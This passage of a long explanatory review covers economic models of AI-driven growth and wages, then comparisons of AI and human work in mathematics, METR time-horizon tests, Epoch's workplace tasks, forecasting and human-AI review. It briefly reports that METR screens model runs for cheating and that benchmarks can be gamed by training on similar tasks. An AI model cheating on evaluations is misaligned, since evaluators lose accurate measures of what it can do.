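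The 87% depends heavily on the chatbot's answers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, people and other sources could account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual growth. Jones and Tonetti report no lost share for that case. The lost share also varies with the elasticity, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. A share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

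The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people, and in March they lowered this to three. In February, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". In the March draft, which gives the 87%, they warn that their numbers may change again. The evidence that automation mattered a great deal is stronger than the evidence for any exact share.

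### Two simulations of future growth

Jones and Tonetti then add a feedback loop in which automation speeds itself up. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting rise in output can fund more research. They simulate this process under two assumptions about how quickly machines improve.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady growth. An abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gain in output by 2060 at 19%.

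In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and the model reaches a singularity shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. But the simulation begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the historical rate, so its economy differs from the real one from the start.

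The results differ so much because the feedback has a threshold. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a single number. If it is below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above one, growth explodes. The number is about 2 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though it would get there extremely slowly. At 0.9, it would settle at 9%. The next few decades of the slow simulation are therefore much more predictable than its distant future.

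Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. Tasks they suggest people might keep for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. But in the slow simulation, the two cases look the same for 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show that some tasks will always need people.

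Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. He expects such weak links to delay the benefits of AI but thinks they may bring its dangers sooner. A company needs every link in a chain to work, but an attacker needs to break only one, so an AI that is superhuman only at programming could already help someone hack the financial system.

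Research also has weak links. In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Choosing a promising material is often only the start of a project, since someone still has to find out whether it is useful. Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on how many of its research tasks AI can do, how much better than people it does them, and how much progress on one task depends on the others.

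### Whether history is a good guide to AI

Critics mostly accept that some tasks are weak links that limit growth, but they doubt that the past rate of automation is a good guide to a technology that may learn to do every task.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the economist Dominic Coey (2026) observes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, although companies have strong reasons to work on whichever task is holding them back. The model also does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI. And AI may change how research works, for example by helping scientists combine earlier results or choose better experiments, in which case estimates from past decades would be too low.

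Companies had reasons to work on bottlenecks in the past too, so the historical rate of automation already includes some of that effort. Coey's point about research is harder to answer with historical data, because no earlier machine could do much of the reasoning involved.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number could grow much faster than the human population. In Jones and Tonetti's terms these are a kind of machine, and adding more of them would not help with a task that none of them can do. They would matter more if they could do the remaining tasks or make people better at them. Jones and Tonetti exclude the second possibility by assuming that a better computer does not improve a person's work within a task. This is a real limitation, since people often use AI as an assistant.

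The blog Bayesian Investor makes the simpler objection that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. Its author expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth requires, including physical ones, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Energy might still limit the economy, but a shortage of workers would not. The author also points out that the data behind the slow simulation end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much.

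Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this. Growth in the model explodes if machines can do everything, and the blog's author says the model should reproduce the higher forecast with faster automation. The disagreement is about dates, and above all about robots. In a talk in May, Jones defended a slower timetable by pointing out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since the DARPA race of 2005. This is a fair warning about physical work, but it is weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because the cars' developers worked for most of the period since 2005 without today's general-purpose AI. By the time of the talk, Jones had raised the fast simulation's growth rate for 2040 to 13%, and he described his view as an explosion that comes slowly.

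Models that treat tasks as independent may also understate how suddenly the gains from automation arrive. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can let AI carry out several consecutive steps. Comparative advantage can then be a poor guide to who should do each step. A person might be slightly better than AI at the third of five steps, but handing the work over and back could cost the firm more than it gains from the person's advantage. A small improvement in AI can therefore turn several separate tools into one automatic process. This makes gains uneven over time, but the remaining human tasks still limit growth.

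### Why wages can rise and then fall

If machines are unlimited, automation makes workers richer until the moment it makes them unnecessary. With a limited number of machines, wages can collapse earlier. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.)

Take an economy with nine machines for each worker. A machine does as much work as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity is again 0.5. If machines do a share *m* of the tasks and people do a share *p*, output per worker is

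1 ÷ (*m*² ÷ 9 + *p*²)

as long as firms use machines for every task they can. The wage is what one more worker would add to output.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 68% | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

In the model, wages more than quadruple and then return to their starting level, even though people are still essential for a tenth of the tasks. Wages fall because there are eventually enough people to do all the human tasks, so an additional worker is worth no more than an additional machine.

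With 99 machines for each worker instead of nine, the wage at 90% automation would rise to about 30. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages keep rising if investors build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce, but collapse once machines can do everything, however much people save.

Whether machines can eventually do every human task depends on how difficult the hardest tasks are. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Because the brain's computing power is finite, they consider the possibility that this difficulty has a maximum. They also consider the case where it has no maximum and some tasks always remain for humans. Wages can then rise forever, provided that enough difficult tasks are left at each stage.

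They simulate four cases. In the first, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise at about their historical rate. In the second and third, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years respectively, the two ends of a range that Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Output in these two cases grows about ten times as fast as in the first, but wages collapse as machines come close to automating the last tasks. In the fourth, AI rapidly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages fall at first, then recover once investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. A fall in wages would therefore not prove that human work was about to disappear.

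In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) argues that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers, but only if machines vastly outperform the people they replace. Vastly better machines make the output of automated tasks so plentiful that people spend more of their money on what humans still do, whereas a machine that is barely cheaper than a person takes away that person's task with almost no benefit to anyone else.

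In his May talk, Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to single occupations. He expects that automating 75% of a radiologist's tasks could raise radiologists' pay, because they do more than read scans. He expects Uber drivers' pay to fall if a machine can do everything they do. But whether radiologists gain also depends on how many people can do the remaining quarter of the job.

### Whether new tasks can rescue human work

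Automation has never used up the supply of human work, partly because people have kept inventing new kinds of it. A study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, cited in Korinek and colleagues' paper on scenarios to 2030, found that new tasks for workers roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987. But between 1987 and 2017, the economy created only about half as many new tasks as machines took over.

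Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would protect workers from AGI. They argue that a new job usually recombines old mental abilities. A prompt engineer, for instance, decides what output to aim for, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People could do each of these things long before chatbots existed, and a machine that can do them all can also do the new job. New tasks would help workers only if they required something machines could not do, or if customers insisted on a person.

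Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks for a different reason. If every task is essential, adding one gives the economy another possible weak link and may lower output. They instead treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, rather than by hand. This keeps the model simple, but it fits farming better than work that serves a new purpose.

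Society can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation could have a similar effect in their model, but society would give up a growing fraction of its output.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues apply the many-task model to the next few years. They divide workers into a cognitive group (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. In their model, AI can take over tasks only in the cognitive group, which includes about 62% of American workers. Displaced workers have to look for other jobs, so the model also produces unemployment.

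The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one. The modest scenario has one new human task for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario has one for every four, and the extreme scenario has none.

| Start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
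| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the average wage rises because workers outside the cognitive group become the weak link and earn much more. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, while capital owners' income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' losses. This is roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and they know of no transfer on that scale in response to new technology.

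GDP in this scenario is 32% higher than without AI, even though AI does only about half of cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti calculated a GDP gain of less than a fifth from unlimited amounts of all cognitive work. The two models use different elasticities, 0.5 and 0.3. In Korinek and colleagues' model, many displaced workers also find other jobs, and investors enlarge the capital stock by 56%. Weak links limit growth much less when workers and investment can move to them.

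The effect on wages is even less certain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI if investors respond less to higher returns, and 30% higher if they supply as much capital as firms want at the usual return. The effect also depends on how quickly employers adjust wages. If cognitive wages adjust immediately, they fall by 42% and hardly any additional workers lose their jobs. If wages adjust very slowly, they end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

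Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030 and put the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% thought it would cut the time by at least half.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and the fall in spending that mass unemployment would probably cause. Nearly all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, and Korinek and colleagues say that the data so far can't rule out any of them. They assume that AI will be able to affect 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030, and their model cannot test that assumption.

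## Direct comparisons of machine and human reasoning

Economists have to assume how many tasks machines will be able to do, but researchers can test this for one kind of work at a time by comparing what machines and people produce. As of December 2026, the results look contradictory. Machines have solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve for decades, but when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own everyday work, none did any task to the standard it expects of its staff. It is hard to tell whether the best AI systems or the best people are better at predicting elections and wars.

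### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025, which put them level with the world's best school pupils. Since then, AI systems have been compared with professional mathematicians on problems that none of them had solved. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten such problems by an internal version of its Astra model. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the computing needed to find all the solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help.

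On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for mathematics at this level.

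The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and his colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost, including failed attempts, was between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress, which is cheap for work that can take a mathematician years.

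The best-known result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in the outer eighth on each side. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the result as a four-page note on Alpöge's website and 17 million lines of Lean code.

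The October result is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of that number to roughly 100 trillion, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 100 million.

People contributed different amounts to these results. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI mostly gave its model one prompt per problem for the October papers, although it published the prompts for only ten proofs and used a different procedure for the zeta function. The Quantum Insider (2026) describes another case with little guidance in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. A research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The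 conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

Two sets of papers followed in December. According to Radar Digital, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. GeekRadar credits an internal OpenAI model with disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

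The October papers are good evidence of what a machine can do nearly alone once people have picked the problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together, but it can't by itself show what either would have managed alone.

A problem may also be open because few people have worked on it, and solving it is then weak evidence of how machines compare with mathematicians. To address this, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were solved in any year. djbinder calls AI superhuman at finding solutions to open problems, which is a fair description given these figures.

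### Recombination and new ideas

Brute search does not appear to be the main reason the machines succeed. A single counterexample disproves a general statement, so a computer could find one without much insight by trying enormous numbers of candidates. If AI mostly worked this way, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results. Among the 300 most discussed problems, djbinder finds that they account for a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372.

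The results also contradict Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model can only reflect what people have already written, if it means that a model can't discover anything people didn't know. A weaker version, that models only combine old ideas in new ways, partly fits the zeta paper. The paper contains a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers are left after removing those with certain factors, but its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Human mathematicians also combine existing methods much of the time, so the weaker version doesn't distinguish them from machines.

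Another October paper concerns whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. Extending the argument to fractions seemed to require a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

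Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and one of the two people the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is named after, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) of "clever new ideas" in the papers. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood those ideas could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. None of this tests the narrower form of Felin and Holweg's argument, which is about theories that someone has to check against the physical world.

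Many mathematical problems remain unsolved. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the problems it tried. In late November, Yam News listed P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and part of the Yang–Mills problem as still open. These are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

### How long a task can a model complete?

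Mathematical ability can be measured by counting solved problems, since each problem is either solved or not. For other work, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed.

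It then runs each model six times on every task and looks for runs in which the model cheated. Finally it fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *s* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Suppose that a model has a horizon of 27 hours and that *s* is 1, chosen here for simple arithmetic. The model would then succeed on 96% of tasks that take a person one hour and 80% of those that take just under seven hours. For a 99% success rate, the tasks would have to be about 16 minutes long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. But an employer who must avoid mistakes would care more about the 99% horizon than the headline figure.

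A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long an AI can work without help. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. If its horizon is two hours, its chance of completing a particular two-hour task can still be well above or below even. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

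The professionals in METR's comparisons start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. An employee who already knew the project would need less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

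### Why the measurements are getting worse

The METR post's title also says that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that models can now do some of the longest tasks in the tests, which leaves little data to show where their ability ends. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

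Longer tests are expensive because people have to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each one would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR has often had to estimate human times instead of measuring them. In January, it had measured times for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

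*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's typical worker was unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individual workers differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, and a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

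Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the earlier growth less impressive than it looked, but it is not much of an objection to growth since March 2025, because the horizon had already passed 30 minutes by then.

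A more basic problem is that developers can train a model on any kind of task a computer can grade. METR (2026) concedes that, to avoid overstating real-world ability, it would have to make gradable tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about an earlier set of tasks, only 14 of which were in the range that mattered most for leading models. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, which companies were already training their models to do. Getting one or two more of them right would greatly lengthen a model's horizon.

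Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

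The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. Naam first uses the scores of September's best models on an index of many benchmarks to estimate a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. When Naam matches the models as well as the success rate, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold.

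A gap that large is unlikely to be all measurement error, but the 80% threshold exaggerates it. If one request in four fails for reasons unrelated to its length, perhaps because of unclear instructions or an impossible task, the model can't reach 80% at any task length, and its measured horizon would be close to zero even if it handled every other request perfectly. Naam's horizons also come from converting one kind of score into another, and METR did not measure them. The comparison is better evidence that real requests are messy than that models can manage only 12 minutes of work.

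### Work that people grade by hand

Epoch AI avoids the problem of automatic grading by having people judge the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the context and use the tools that the job requires, and graders hold its work to the standard they would apply to a colleague's. The models are thus measured against an employer's standard rather than against a person doing the same task. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

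The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the newest from both companies. Fable 5.2 reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Work can score 82% and still completely fail to meet the standard, because the missing 18% may be the part that matters. A research report can have every figure right and still be useless if it buries the main finding. Epoch observed something close to this in research tasks, where the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important results.

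They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious weakness, because a system that can't recognise a better report can't detect when its own needs another draft.

Results on the Remote Labor Index are more favourable. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems real freelance projects that clients had paid for and measured how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

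The best model can therefore match a paid freelancer on about two projects in five and still fail to match Epoch's staff at anything. The type of work probably explains much of this difference. Clients who hire a stranger have to write down what they want, so a freelance project comes with most of the context it needs. A researcher planning a project inside an organisation has to know what colleagues have already tried and which questions the organisation's readers care about. The freelance result is still a large change in 13 months and is hard to reconcile with the view that machines are good only at puzzles.

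### Predicting events

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed event forecasting as a test of their view that people are already close to the limit set by chance. The forecasting website Metaculus compares AI systems with the combined prediction of its users and with professional forecasters it chooses for their records. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the professionals at 36 on Metaculus's scale and estimated the best AI systems at about 31. The estimate extended the trend and allowed for software that guides a model through its research.

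People and machines also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 questions. People came first and second in the spring of 2026, and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. Partway through the summer tournament, only four of the spring's top ten, two people and two AI systems, were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's systems was 40th.

So much turnover suggests that luck matters a great deal, as expected with 50 questions. The two forecasters in the earlier example face events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One correctly says 70% every time and the other says 60%. Over 50 events, the better forecaster gets the lower Brier score only if at least 33 happen. On average 35 will happen, but in more than one tournament in five the number is 32 or fewer, and the worse forecaster wins. With dozens of entrants of similar skill, the final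 order is an even weaker guide to who is best.

Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams of people, and teams have done well. Metaculus compared a team of professionals with a team of the best AI systems in four successive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals did better each time, though in one quarter the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Those AI systems are now old, so the results are better evidence of the value of teams than of the current gap between people and AI. Machines do best in finance, where Preseen's system beat every human entrant in one Metaculus tournament.

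ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what an AI victory would mean. Its paper *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores statistically for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data helps a machine more than judgement does.

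The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one of them may eventually pass the human score by luck. A system slightly worse than the superforecasters might have a 5% chance of beating their score in any one round. If the rounds are independent, it would then have a 74% chance of doing so at least once in a year of 26 rounds. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is correct. Using a system's average score over many rounds instead of its best would address the problem.

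In early 2026, superforecasters still led the overall ranking. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, the nearest AI's error score was almost 50% higher than theirs (0.59 against 0.40). Good Judgment adds that the long-range questions, which depend more on judgement, have not yet resolved.

Results up to mid-2026 had therefore not refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Machines had caught up with most people and roughly with the best individuals, but they were not clearly ahead, and nobody had shown that they could beat a good team. Parity alone is weak evidence that chance limits everyone, because machines that were still improving and would soon surpass people would have produced the same results.

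### How all of these results can be true

Much of the difference between tasks comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so it works best when a computer can recognise a correct answer immediately, as with a proof in Lean or a program that must pass a set of tests. Newsroom America contrasts these tasks with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

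Event forecasting falls in between. Every question eventually gets a definite answer, but the answer may take months to arrive and depends partly on chance. Developers can train models to forecast using past events, but only if the outcomes weren't in the models' earlier training data.

Automatic checking also makes a low success rate much more useful. OpenAI's model made progress on only 9% of its problems, but this was still one of the largest advances in the history of mathematics, because failed attempts cost little and a computer could check many of the successes. Suppose instead a model wrote business plans and one in ten was excellent. An expert who needed four hours to judge each plan would take 40 hours on average to find an excellent one, and might do better to write the plan themselves.

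The amount of practice material matters too. Programmers have published a lot of code, often with tests attached, and AI companies can generate or buy more exercises like the ones METR uses. But few organisations publish their abandoned research plans with a colleague's explanation of what was wrong. This shortage may be why Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, even though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

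The hardest part of some tasks is deciding what a good result would be. A mathematician who gives a model an open conjecture has already decided this. METR's staff had not when they asked for a useful new test of AI, and neither had Epoch's staff when they asked for the key findings of a project. In those cases, a good result depends on what the reader already knows and how they will use it, which nobody has fully written down. Models also did worse on METR's earlier tasks when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked specific results.

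None of these obstacles has to be permanent. People can grade work that computers can't, companies can pay experts to produce practice material, and a model can ask its user what the report is for. The rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests that such methods already work for projects with a clear brief. Progress on Epoch's tasks has been less even. Claude gained 17 points from one version to the next, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored no higher than GPT-6. Better benchmark scores therefore don't yet guarantee better work on tasks like those Epoch's staff do.

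## Experiments in which people work with AI

Researchers have to test people and machines together to find out whether a person still adds anything to a machine that outperforms them. Psychologists were testing this long before modern AI, using formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Formulas and clinical judgement

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting something about a person, such as whether a patient will recover. An expert can weigh information about the person in their head, or anyone can put it into a formula based on past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the expert, even though many of the formulas were far from the best possible.

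*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and also found that formulas were more accurate than experts' informal judgment, by about 10% on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl later wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that the experts' informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. In many of the others the two methods were about equally accurate, but the formula is then preferable because it costs less.

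The formulas still relied on experts' observations. In one study of psychiatric patients, the "facts" entered into the equation were impressions that only trained staff could have formed. People seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it, so the formula replaced only the expert's judgement.

Meehl also gave the best-known example of a good reason to overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a regular cinema-goer will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg. An expert who overruled the formula only in such cases would improve on it, but experts also see exceptions where there are none.

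### How often a reviewer can afford to be wrong

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a person reviews every answer. If the reviewer corrects 40 of the AI's 100 errors but changes 60 right answers to wrong ones, the total falls to 880, which is worse than the AI alone. With the same 40 corrections but only 20 right answers changed, the total rises to 920.

A reviewer improves accuracy only by correcting more answers than they spoil, which means that

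*c* × (1 − *a*) > *w* × *a*

where *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns.

This gets harder as the AI improves, because a reviewer of the same skill has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. If the AI gets 990 cases right and the reviewer still corrects 40% of its errors, they make only four corrections, so overturning more than four right answers lowers the total. The reviewer who raised the total from 900 to 920 overturned about 2.2% of right answers. At the same rate they would now overturn 22, and the total would fall from 990 to 972.

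Accuracy may not be the right measure if some mistakes are much worse than others. If the four corrected errors were missed cancers and the 22 spoiled answers each led to an unnecessary scan, the reviewer would be worth having as long as a missed cancer is more than 5.5 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

The reviewer could also check fewer cases. Suppose the AI marks 50 of its answers as doubtful, including eight of its ten errors. A reviewer who checks only those 50 will correct about three errors and spoil about one right answer, which raises the number of correct answers to about 992. So checking only the doubtful 5% might improve a very good AI's results, even if the same person would make them worse by checking everything.

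### Combinations compared with the better of the two

Most experiments resemble the case where the person checks everything. For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

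A meta-analysis compared 370 results from very different tasks using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference in average performance by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

| Type of result | Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone |
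|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |

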